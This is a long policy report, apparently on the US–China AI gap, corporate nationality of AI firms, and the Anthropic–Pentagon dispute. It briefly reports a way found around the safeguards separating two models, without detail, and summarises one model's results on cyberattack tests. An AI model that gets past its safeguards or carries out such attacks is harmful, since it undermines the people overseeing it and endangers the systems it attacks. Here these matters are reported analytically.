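CAISI measured the gap between the two countries again two months later in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has estimated how far open models lag, according to The Decoder. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's measure of the gap, which is given as a percentage.

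| Estimate by | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best American and Chinese models, 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and earlier American models, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and earlier American models, June 2026 | About 6 months overall, 4 in cybersecurity |
| UK AISI | Open models and the leading models, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
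| Stanford HAI | Best American and Chinese models in users' votes, March 2026 | 2.7% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | American and Chinese models, June 2026 | 6% |

Stanford's 2.7% figure looks tiny beside the others mainly because of its unit. It comes from Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464, according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment and influence*. On Arena's scale, a 39-point lead means voters should prefer Claude about 56% of the time. The 2.7% means very little because the scale has no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every score, the gap would shrink to 1.6% without any vote changing.

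The votes do show that the two countries' models have become much more alike in ordinary use. Fortune (2026) reported that in May 2023 GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model had fewer than 1,000. With a gap that size, voters would be expected to choose GPT-4 at least 85% of the time. But people who vote on everyday answers rarely set tasks hard enough to separate the best models. CAISI's mathematics tests have the same weakness, since nearly every model now scores above 90%.

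Epoch's seven months and CAISI's eight measure different kinds of lag. For each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese score and counts the time since the best American score was last at or below it, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag therefore grows daily until a Chinese laboratory releases a better model, then drops. Epoch averages the lag over time, including the 14 months that Chinese laboratories took to pass GPT-4. CAISI's figure is for one model at its launch, when the lag is usually near its shortest and journalists write about the model.

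Many people also confuse the lag between countries with the lag between open and closed models. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the two comparisons overlap, but an American open-weight model would shorten the lag between open and closed models without affecting the lag between countries.

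Estimates of the AI gap between the US and China have diverged again since the summer. On 9 October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3%, "the lowest on record". Seven weeks later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reported that the leading American model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the leading Chinese model 47, a gap of 28%. Part of the difference arises because Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests. The latest Epoch comparison cited by Tom's Hardware puts China's lag at six to seven months. Tom's Hardware forecasts that it will reach nine months as Chinese laboratories lose access to rented Nvidia chips and to the outputs of American models.

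### Kimi K3 and the difference between a benchmark lead and a usable one

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared that America's commanding lead was gone. K3 had come first in Arena's test of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). It had also beaten Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in Arena's general ranking, and its price was 40% lower. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote a report called "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*.

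A week after the release, British and American government testers published a preliminary assessment of K3's cyber capabilities (2026). They tested K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never ran its own code on the target, the most serious kind of break-in, while the most capable models did so on 20 of the flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the leading American models reached step 28.5.

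Both sets of results can be correct. A web developer can use K3's lead in front-end coding immediately, but an intelligence agency gains little from it. The usefulness of a benchmark lead depends on the task, the price and whether there are enough chips to serve everyone who wants the model, though people often assume that any lead is usable. K3's price advantage also depends on which model it is compared with. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that K3 cost $0.94 per task, about half as much as Opus 4.8 but close to the $1.04 of OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol.

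K3 may have continued the existing trend in Chinese AI progress. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *On Kimi K3* that the model's preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch's index lay exactly on the Chinese trend line. Analysts were still surprised because, according to Fortune (2026), they had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Anthropic's Fable until early 2027.

### When a single release does matter to a country

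A release matters to a country when it gives one government an ability that others lack for long enough to use it. Anthropic's Mythos Preview is the best recent candidate. CAISI scored it 57 out of 100 on the browser test, compared with 21 for GLM-5.2. The US government also showed that it could deny such models to others, at least briefly, when it put temporary export controls on Mythos and Fable. The advantage may be brief, since 80,000 Hours expects China to have an equally good model within months.

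An open-weight release can affect every country. K3 completed an entire simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders, so this does not prove that K3 could break into a well-run company. But anyone can download K3, including criminals who might attack Chinese companies, so its ability to carry out attacks is a new security problem for both the Chinese and American governments rather than a Chinese gain at America's expense.

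A Chinese model near the frontier would also matter to the competition between states if it had been trained on Chinese chips at a competitive cost, because American export controls would then be much less effective. DeepSeek's R1 was not trained that way. DeepSeek is now moving its software to Huawei's chips, but Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training, when they can get them, for at least the next few years.

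A series of releases is better evidence about a country than any single release. When Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, CAISI judged it only a modest improvement on an earlier DeepSeek model, but took the number of Chinese companies working at that level as a sign of growing depth. Gul (2026) makes the same point in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasting America's three leading companies with a changing group of dozens in China.

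Even with a reliable estimate of the lag, it would still be unclear how much lead a country needs. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that every month counts. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. Without one, almost any good Chinese model can look like a national defeat.

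## Establishing which country an AI firm belongs to

Anyone who counts American and Chinese models assumes that every laboratory has a nationality. That nationality is obvious for Anthropic or Alibaba, but less obvious for a company with Gulf shareholders, a Taiwanese manufacturer or founders who have moved abroad.

At least eight tests are in common use:

- where the company is incorporated, meaning registered as a legal person
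- where it has its headquarters
- where its ultimate parent (the company at the top of the chain of ownership) has its headquarters
- who owns the shares
- where the staff work, or where they come from
- where the data centres are
- where the revenue comes from
- which government can compel the firm to act

An AI firm can be incorporated in one country, run from another and owned by investors elsewhere. ByteDance is a Cayman Islands company that runs its business from Beijing, and it has said that global investors own about 60% of it.

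### Reich and Tyson on who "we" are

American economists argued about how to decide a company's nationality when Japanese companies were building factories in the United States. Robert Reich, then at Harvard, published "Who Is Us?" in the Harvard Business Review in 1990. He compared two imaginary companies. Corporation A has American owners and headquarters, but most of its employees and complex manufacturing are abroad. Corporation B has foreign owners and headquarters, but most of its employees and manufacturing are in the United States. Reich thought B mattered more to America's economic future, because living standards depend on what a country's people can do. He restated the argument in The American Prospect in 1991, writing that governments should worry less about corporate nationality and more about whether workers are gaining the skills they need.

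Laura Tyson, an economist who later chaired President Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers, replied in "They Are Not Us", also in The American Prospect. She thought Reich had asked the right question, but that the companies he described hardly existed. In 1988, American multinationals still had 78% of their assets and 74% of their employees at home, and both shares had risen since 1977. American companies did only 8.6% of their research and development abroad, and in manufacturing they paid employees at home about 17% more than those in their affiliates in other developed countries. She found virtually no real examples of Corporation B.

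Two of Tyson's other arguments don't depend on those figures. The first is that in a market with few sellers, a foreign company may pay and train Americans as well as a domestic one does, yet drive domestic firms out and leave buyers dependent on a few foreign suppliers. Six Japanese companies dominated the memory-chip market, and Tyson saw compelling evidence that Japanese suppliers had used their power over foreign computer makers during a shortage in 1987 and 1988. She therefore thought Washington might reasonably favour a Texas Instruments plant in Japan over a Fujitsu plant in the United States. The second argument is about defence, where she concluded that foreign firms would never be just like American ones, although she wrote that even there control of production sometimes matters more than ownership.

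Clinton told Tyson in 1992 that she had been right and Reich wrong, but Tyson and Reich agreed about most policies. Both wanted to spend on education, infrastructure and research, and both generally welcomed foreign investment. Tyson (2005) summarised her position by saying that the American economy's competitiveness is linked to that of American multinationals, and that policy should keep the country attractive for high-wage production. Reich could have accepted the second claim.

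Tyson's description still fits the American laboratories, which do most of their research at home. Britain's Google DeepMind, however, is close to a Corporation B. An American company has owned it since 2014, but its headquarters and many of its researchers are in London. British workers gain skills and salaries, so by Reich's reasoning DeepMind is a British asset. But Google's parent company, Alphabet, receives the profits and decides who may use the models, so a British defence minister would have good reason to follow Tyson instead.

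Data centres complicate both arguments. A car factory brings assets and jobs to the same place, but an AI company can install billions of dollars' worth of chips in a country and employ few people there. Building abroad may therefore take few jobs from the company's home country, while giving the host government power over the hardware.

### Four firms, eight tests

| Test | OpenAI | xAI | Nvidia | Manus |
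|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | Delaware | Texas (SpaceX) | Delaware | Singapore (operating company) |
| Headquarters | San Francisco | Starbase, Texas (SpaceX) | Santa Clara, California | Singapore, previously China |
| Ultimate parent | OpenAI Foundation, a US non-profit, has control | SpaceX | None | Butterfly Effect; Meta until the sale was undone |
| Shareholders | Microsoft, the foundation, SoftBank, UAE funds and others | Elon Musk, Gulf funds and others | Mostly investment funds | Chinese investment firms, Tencent and others |
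| Staff | Mostly in the US | Mostly in the US | In 38 countries | Chinese founders; core staff moved to Singapore |
| Data centres or factories | Mostly in the US, some in the UAE | Tennessee; one planned in Saudi Arabia | Chips made mainly in Taiwan | Relies on other companies' models |
| Revenue | Worldwide, except China and some other countries | About a fifth of SpaceX's is from the US government | US, Singapore, Taiwan, China | Users outside China |
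| Governments that can compel it | US; UAE over sites there | US; Saudi Arabia over a site there | US; Taiwan over its manufacturer; China over its Chinese buyers | China, Singapore |

People easily overestimate foreign stakes in AI laboratories because the sums are so large. Japan's SoftBank agreed in February 2026 to put another $30 billion into OpenAI and paid the last instalment in October. The investment would bring its total to $64.6 billion and its stake to about 13%, according to SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). About 13% of the profit from any rise in OpenAI's value therefore goes to a Japanese company, but SoftBank does not control OpenAI, because the OpenAI Foundation appoints the board.

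The Emirati stake is smaller still. CNA's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* reported that OpenAI raised the money in November 2026 from investors including SoftBank and Abu Dhabi's MGX. TMTPost's *阿联酋投资者集团将成OpenAI新一轮融资最大投资方* reported that a group of UAE investors, including MGX, would be the largest contributor to the full round. The whole $11 billion would buy less than 1% of OpenAI, and the $20 billion OpenAI hoped to raise in total would buy less than 2%. MGX also holds shares from earlier rounds.

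The UAE may gain more influence over OpenAI from its data centres than from its shares, because a 2% stake is too small to outvote the other shareholders, while the government can cut off electricity to a data centre on its territory. The Paypers' *OpenAI reportedly in talks for USD 30 bln raise ahead of IPO* (2026) relays a CNBC report that OpenAI might receive computing capacity in the UAE along with the investment. Habertürk's *OpenAI'ın değeri 1,25 trilyon dolar oldu* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also agreed to supply Abu Dhabi's state oil company, ADNOC, with models running on computers in the country.

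xAI's Saudi shareholder has even less control. Humain, an AI company that belongs to the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, invested $3 billion in xAI shortly before the merger with SpaceX and called itself "a significant minority shareholder", according to Semafor's *Saudi’s HUMAIN invests $3B in Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). The merger turned its holding into SpaceX shares. Haqqin.az's *Саудовцы вложат миллиарды в стартап Маска* put the new stake at 0.24%, which fits the combined company's reported value of $1.25 trillion.

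SpaceX then sold shares to the public in June 2026. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Gulf Investors Shape Wall Street's Biggest-Ever IPO* (2026) called Gulf investors the backbone of the $75 billion sale. But SpaceX was worth $1.78 trillion when trading began, so all the shares on offer amounted to only about 4% of the company. They carried an even smaller share of the votes, because SpaceX has another class of shares with ten votes each instead of one. SpaceX expected Musk to hold about 82.4% of the votes after the sale.

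Revenue can be misleading too, because a company's most important customer may be a commercial rival rather than a state. The US government provides roughly a fifth of SpaceX's revenue, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX’s biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026), and SpaceX warned investors that foreign buyers might avoid it because it seemed too close to the US government. Yet Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for compute. Over a year, that would be about four times what the government paid in 2025.

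Even the location of Nvidia's revenue is uncertain. In the year to January 2025, it attributed 47% of sales to the United States, 18% to Singapore, 16% to Taiwan and 13% to China including Hong Kong, mostly based on billing addresses. Nvidia explained that customers used Singapore to centralize invoicing and that shipments there made up less than 2% of revenue, so Singapore's larger share does not mean it was a bigger market for AI chips than China.

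### Manus

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as browsing the internet and writing reports. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In the summer of 2025 it rebranded Manus as a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). It also stopped serving Chinese users. The US government was already unsure which country the company belonged to. Press reports that year said the Treasury had asked Benchmark, a Californian investor, whether its stake in Manus fell under American limits on investment in Chinese AI.

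Meta announced on 29 December 2025 that it was buying Manus for about $2 billion. Manus was then Singaporean by headquarters and American by ultimate parent, but Beijing applied neither test. On 27 April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission announced that China's foreign-investment review office had prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it, according to Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*. ChinaTechNews' *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026) reports that Meta maintained the deal "complied fully with applicable law". Meta still gave up Manus, which became independent again on 1 September.

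China had several ways to apply pressure. According to Boursorama's *La start-up d'IA Manus lève plus de 500 millions de dollars* (2026), it had stopped two of the founders from travelling abroad, though both appeared at a product launch in Singapore in September. Meta also earned about $18 billion from advertisers in China in 2024, far more than it paid for Manus. It is unclear which mattered most, but Beijing could still put pressure on the founders and Meta after the headquarters moved.

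Manus has since moved closer to China. In July, Dina (2026) reported in *Tencent in talks to become Manus’ largest shareholder* that Tencent, a Chinese technology group, was seeking the biggest stake. In October, Manus raised over $500 million in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, with Tencent among the other investors. Press reports put the company's value at $4 billion, twice what Meta had paid. Manus is still headquartered in Singapore but is hiring a team to build products for Chinese customers, according to Global Times' *Manus builds China team, pushes for domestic comeback after Meta acquisition unwound*.

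### Where the researchers come from

American laboratories look least American when judged by where their staff come from. MacroPolo, a former think tank of the Paulson Institute in Chicago, studied researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and grouped them by the country where they took their first degree. Of the researchers in the top fifth who worked at American institutions in 2022, 38% had studied in China and 37% in the United States, up from 27% and 31% in 2019. These figures include universities as well as companies, and a first degree is only a rough guide to citizenship.

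The Carnegie Endowment followed 100 leading Chinese researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 and found in 2025 that 87 still were. Some do leave, as Yao Shunyu did when he moved from OpenAI to Tencent. China also depends less on researchers returning than it once did. A 2025 Hoover Institution study of DeepSeek found that more than half of the company's researchers had never studied or worked outside China.

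A person's origin is a poor test of which country benefits from their work. An engineer from Wuhan who works for an American company in San Francisco adds to that company's abilities for as long as she stays. Her origin is relevant to two narrower questions: how much an American laboratory would lose if visas became harder to get, and whether another government could put pressure on her or her family.

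### The tests that states and firms now apply

Since late 2023, the US has required a licence to export advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips are going. A Malaysian subsidiary of Alibaba therefore counts as Chinese under this rule. The rule is harder to enforce when a buyer has changed its headquarters or hides its parent, as US officials have suspected of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips.

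Other rules are based on ownership share, and their thresholds differ. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm at least half owned by them. That November, during a trade truce with Beijing, it suspended the rule for a year. The 2024 law on TikTok and similar apps sets the threshold at 20% ownership from a "foreign adversary" country. It also covers companies under such a country's direction or control, since a shareholder with a smaller stake may still control a company.

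Anthropic wrote a similar rule for its own customers in September 2025. It barred companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places it doesn't serve, such as China, regardless of where the customer's own office is. Anthropic said a government can require a parent company to share data or help its intelligence services, and the parent can pass the demand to a subsidiary abroad. An executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

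Manus could count as Chinese under one of these rules but not another. If Chinese companies now own more than half of it, Anthropic would have to refuse its business. An exporter could still sell it chips without the parent-company licence if US officials accepted Singapore as its real headquarters.

### Choosing the test

| Question | Most useful test |
|---|---|
| Who taxes the profits? | Incorporation, place of management, and where the firm books its profits |
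| Who receives the profits? | Shareholders |
| Whose workers gain jobs and skills? | Where the staff work |
| Who could cut off the hardware? | Location of data centres and factories |
| Whose customers could hurt the firm by leaving? | Source of revenue |
| Who could obtain its data or block a sale? | Which governments can compel the firm |

For tax purposes, the United States treats a company as domestic if it is incorporated there, while Britain does so if the company is either incorporated or centrally managed in Britain. The nationality of a company's shareholders matters when judging a subsidy, because foreign owners receive part of any extra profit.

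For security purposes, an AI firm often belongs to more than one country. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can demand data that an American company controls, even if it is stored abroad. If OpenAI keeps a customer's data in Abu Dhabi, the United States can order the company to hand it over, while the UAE has power over the building where it is stored. A security review should therefore list every government with power over the firm and what each could reach, whether the founders, the data, the chips or the sales.

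## Tracing a market lead into military and state power

A firm's market lead helps its government only if several other conditions hold, and any of them can fail. Anthropic, for example, is American by almost every measure, but the US military spent much of 2026 removing the company's models from its classified systems.

| Step | What can stop it |
|---|---|
| A firm in the country has the best model | A foreign firm overtakes it, or the model leads only on tasks the state doesn't need |
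| The government gets access | The firm refuses the government's terms, or the government bans the firm |
| The model runs on secure systems | Security vetting, testing, too little compute on classified networks |
| Forces and agencies change how they work | Untrained staff, software that doesn't connect to the model, old procedures |
| Rivals lack an equivalent | They catch up, copy the model or download an open-weight one |

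Most claims that a new model strengthens a country concern only the quality of the model.

### Leading industries or wide adoption

Scholars of international relations disagree about how much a lead in a new industry is worth. George Modelski and William Thompson's *Leading Sectors and World Powers* (1996) is a classic statement of the older account. A country whose firms pioneer a major industry earns unusually high profits there until others catch up, and this wealth helps pay for the military forces it uses to lead the world. By this reasoning, a government should care a great deal whether its country's AI laboratories stay ahead.

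Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes this in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that general-purpose technologies shift the balance of power by spreading through a whole economy, which takes decades. The country that adopts the technology most widely gains the most, even if another country leads in inventing it.

Ding tests the two accounts on three industrial revolutions. He attributes Britain's rise to the spread of iron machinery through many trades, rather than to the cotton industry, which often gets the credit. Britain had more mechanics than France who could install and adapt machines, although France had excellent scientists. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the new chemical industry, and its firms made nearly 90% of the world's synthetic dyes. But the United States became the leading economy, because factories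 in many American industries adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts. In the last case, Japan's dominance in memory chips worried Laura Tyson, but American businesses put computers to wider use, and Japan never overtook the United States.

The countries that came out ahead had what Ding calls skill infrastructure, the education and training that widen the pool of people able to apply a technology. For AI, he counts the universities that employ at least one researcher who has published at a leading AI conference. He found 159 in the United States and 29 in China. He deliberately set a low threshold, so a famous department counts the same as a modest one. But the count is based on research, so it misses engineers who learn on the job. It also dates from the early 2020s, which makes it a weak guide to China's current workforce.

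Three cases can't settle the argument, especially since the United States also had a huge home market and plentiful resources. AI could also break the pattern if it speeds up AI research enough to keep the leader ahead. Ding's theory is strongest on economic growth and weaker on narrow tools, such as a model that finds software flaws.

Ding and Allan Dafoe extended the theory to armed forces in *Engines of Power* (2023), using the example of electricity. They found that electricity's military effects were broad and slow to arrive, and that it favoured armed forces backed by a strong civilian electrical industry. China's AI+ Initiative stresses adoption, with a target of more than 70% penetration for AI agents and smart devices by 2027.

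### When a laboratory refuses its government's terms

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the best test so far of whether the state can use a firm's lead. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The Intercept sued for the contract papers, and its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to warfighting.

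Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the military had installed it.

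In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Hegseth's January memo required a similar clause in all the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous killing. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote existing surveillance law.

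Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him three days to agree. If Amodei did not, Hegseth would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which can shut a company out of defence contracts. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The two threats are hard to reconcile because the first implies that the company is a danger and the second that it is indispensable.

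Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and gave the military six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation in March was narrower and covered national security systems. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, Justice Department lawyers told the California court that contractors could still use Claude in work for other customers.

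The government had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Decision | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the government, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
| Main reasoning | The government punished Anthropic for its criticism, and the evidence of a sabotage risk was slim | Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and its motives don't matter |
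| Position in early December | Ruling in force | Designation in force; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

In California, Judge Rita Lin pointed to the government's conduct. Emil Michael, the under secretary of war, wrote the memo justifying the designation. A day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about contract language, writing "I think we are very close here." The government later conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other opaque AI model.

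In Washington, the government had also abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude after installation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trains the model and could influence later versions. Judge Gregory Katsas had raised this at the hearing, observing that the military would soon need a very different model from the one it had, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). This is the government's best point, because a customer that relies on a laboratory also depends on its future models, which it can't inspect in advance.

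Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports that, in her reading, this law does not let the government blacklist a contractor for openly enforcing its limits. The disagreement is about whether an openly declared limit can count as a threat to the buyer. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, sides with the Pentagon, arguing that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. But the Pentagon could have dealt with that uncertainty by choosing another supplier, which Judge Lin agreed it was free to do.

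On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

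On 20 November, a day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that the company was still definitely a supply-chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which goes well beyond the two restrictions the California court described. The White House still works with Anthropic and included it in a 3 December meeting about carrying out the administration's AI accord, under which companies promise internal controls and outside audits, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

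The Pentagon therefore could not use Anthropic's lead on its own terms. A government without a controlling stake in a laboratory can negotiate with it, go to another supplier or try to compel it. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so nobody knows whether the courts would have let him force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions.

The refusal hurt the military less than it might have, because other laboratories were willing to sell. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. But OpenAI says its contracts exclude mass domestic surveillance and the direction of autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If OpenAI's limits are as firm as Anthropic's, the quarrel was less about those uses than about who decides and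 how publicly a supplier may object. Amodei doubted that OpenAI's limits were as firm, and in an internal memo he called its safeguards "safety theater". Outsiders can't easily check, since many of the papers The Intercept obtained are heavily redacted.

### Keeping a model from others

The government found it much easier to restrict a model than to obtain one on its own terms. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's employees, could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, two versions of its most advanced model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. Until then, export controls had mostly covered chips and other goods, but this one also covered access to a model over the internet.

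The reason was a security flaw. According to Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, Amazon had reported a way around the safeguards that separate Fable, the public version, from the more dangerous Mythos. Anthropic replied that the method was simple and that similar ones worked on other companies' models. It then switched off both models for its customers, so Americans also lost access because of a rule about foreigners.

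In late June the department let selected American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with officials on protocols for future models. The department kept the right to bring the controls back, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*.

That same month the White House asked OpenAI to delay the public launch of GPT-5.6 and give the model first to a few approved partners. OpenAI objected to making this the long-term default. The government did not need to issue an export order, but OpenAI had just seen from the controls on Anthropic what the alternative might look like.

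These cases show that a government can cut off others' access to a model within days, even if it can't make the developer supply the model for every purpose. But withholding Mythos from foreigners did not help the army use it.

### From access to daily use

A military can't use a new model as soon as it is released. The Pentagon spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before granting it a Top Secret clearance. Anthropic could then supply successive models, but cloud providers and the department tested each new version before approving it. Installed models don't update themselves like ordinary software, so the military has to replace the whole model to get a better one. By the time it has installed one model, a newer one may be the most capable.

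Michael now thinks the Pentagon was wrong to rely on a single model. In September he said that 90% of the classified work had moved off Claude, according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. He also said users of Maven, a military data and targeting system, preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok faster. He had forced the change, so he had a strong motive to say this, and he gave no test results.

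A better model may not help if staff can't use it properly. One official told Vincent that he pays for Claude at home and can do in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, did not let him build agents or connect a model to his inbox. This is one anonymous account, but if it is typical, the Pentagon would gain more from connecting its existing models than from buying slightly better ones.

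A simple formula describes how slow adoption affects a lead. Suppose one country is L months ahead of another in capability, and needs T months to put a new model to work while the other needs T′ months. The leader then has the capability in use L + T′ − T months before its rival.

Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than six to twelve months in most cases, according to Fraza's *Anthropic відклала запуск нової моделі ШІ через питання безпеки* (2026). If the lag is eight months and both countries need a year to adopt a model, America has it in use eight months earlier. If America needs two years and China one, China has it in use four months earlier, even though its laboratories produced it later. These adoption times are invented, and real adoption is gradual, but the formula shows where the two accounts differ. The leading-industry account emphasizes the lag between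 laboratories, L, while Ding emphasizes the difference in adoption times, T′ − T.

A tool that finds software flaws may take weeks to adopt, so almost all the advantage comes from how far rival models lag behind. For logistics or planning, which involve thousands of people, adoption probably matters more than a few months' difference between models.

### Civil-military fusion in China

Americans who fear China's AI companies often assume that Beijing can use whatever they build. The Chinese government has a national strategy of civil-military fusion, removing barriers between civilian industry and the armed forces so that each can use the other's technology. A 2017 Chinese law obliges organisations to support intelligence work. A Chinese laboratory could hardly refuse the military in public and then win in court, as Anthropic did in California.

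Chinese military procurement looks less unified than the strategy. A study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined 343 AI contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2020. Most of the suppliers were private technology companies, many of them founded since 2010. A second CSET study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), covered 2,857 award notices from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence groups and their research institutes were still the leading suppliers, although many private firms and civilian universities also won work. Neither study shows the military depending on products from the best-known laboratories. Both rely on published notices, so they miss secret purchases, which may include the most important ones.

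Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai reached a similar view in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021). They described the strategy as more an aspiration than an achievement, and as partly an attempt to copy existing cooperation between American industry and defence. The Pentagon's contracts with four laboratories are a fairly good example of such cooperation.

The Chinese military uses DeepSeek's models. Reuters found about a dozen military tenders in 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek, and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. But DeepSeek publishes its models' parameters, so the military can use them without a military-civil fusion policy or the company's consent. It can use American open-weight models in the same way. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers with links to the Chinese military had built an intelligence tool called ChatBIT from Meta's Llama. Meta's terms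 prohibited military use, but Meta had no practical way to enforce them.

China's system therefore makes AI models easier to access, but its officers still have to secure them, connect them to other software and learn to use them. They also have fewer advanced chips for this work.

### Tax, standards and foreign dependence

A successful AI industry can strengthen a state even if the military never uses its products, most simply by paying tax. In the year to January 2025, Nvidia recorded about $11 billion in income tax, equal to a little over 1% of US defence spending, though some of it went to other governments. A technical lead adds little tax revenue unless it brings in profits or wages. A laboratory that spends more than it earns pays little corporate tax however good its model is, although its staff pay tax on their salaries.

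Technical standards are a second route. A company whose designs become the norm may collect patent fees, and its home government may gain influence over how other countries build their networks. AI has produced weaker examples so far. In 2024, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to other software, and OpenAI and Google adopted it the following year. Anyone can use it for free, which helped it spread but leaves the US government with little to withhold from other countries.

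Foreign dependence gives a government more direct power. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue that a state can exploit a network whose centre lies within its reach by gathering information that passes through it or by cutting others off. American cloud services and AI models allow both in principle, and the June controls showed how fast a cut-off could happen. The US government was worried about a security flaw and had no dispute with most of the foreign customers who lost access.

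This power weakens if customers prepare for its use. A foreign bank that lost Fable for nearly three weeks has a reason to keep a second supplier. A foreign ministry has a reason to run an open-weight model on its own computers, even if that model is slightly worse, because the Commerce Department can't switch it off.

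## How each race speeds up the other

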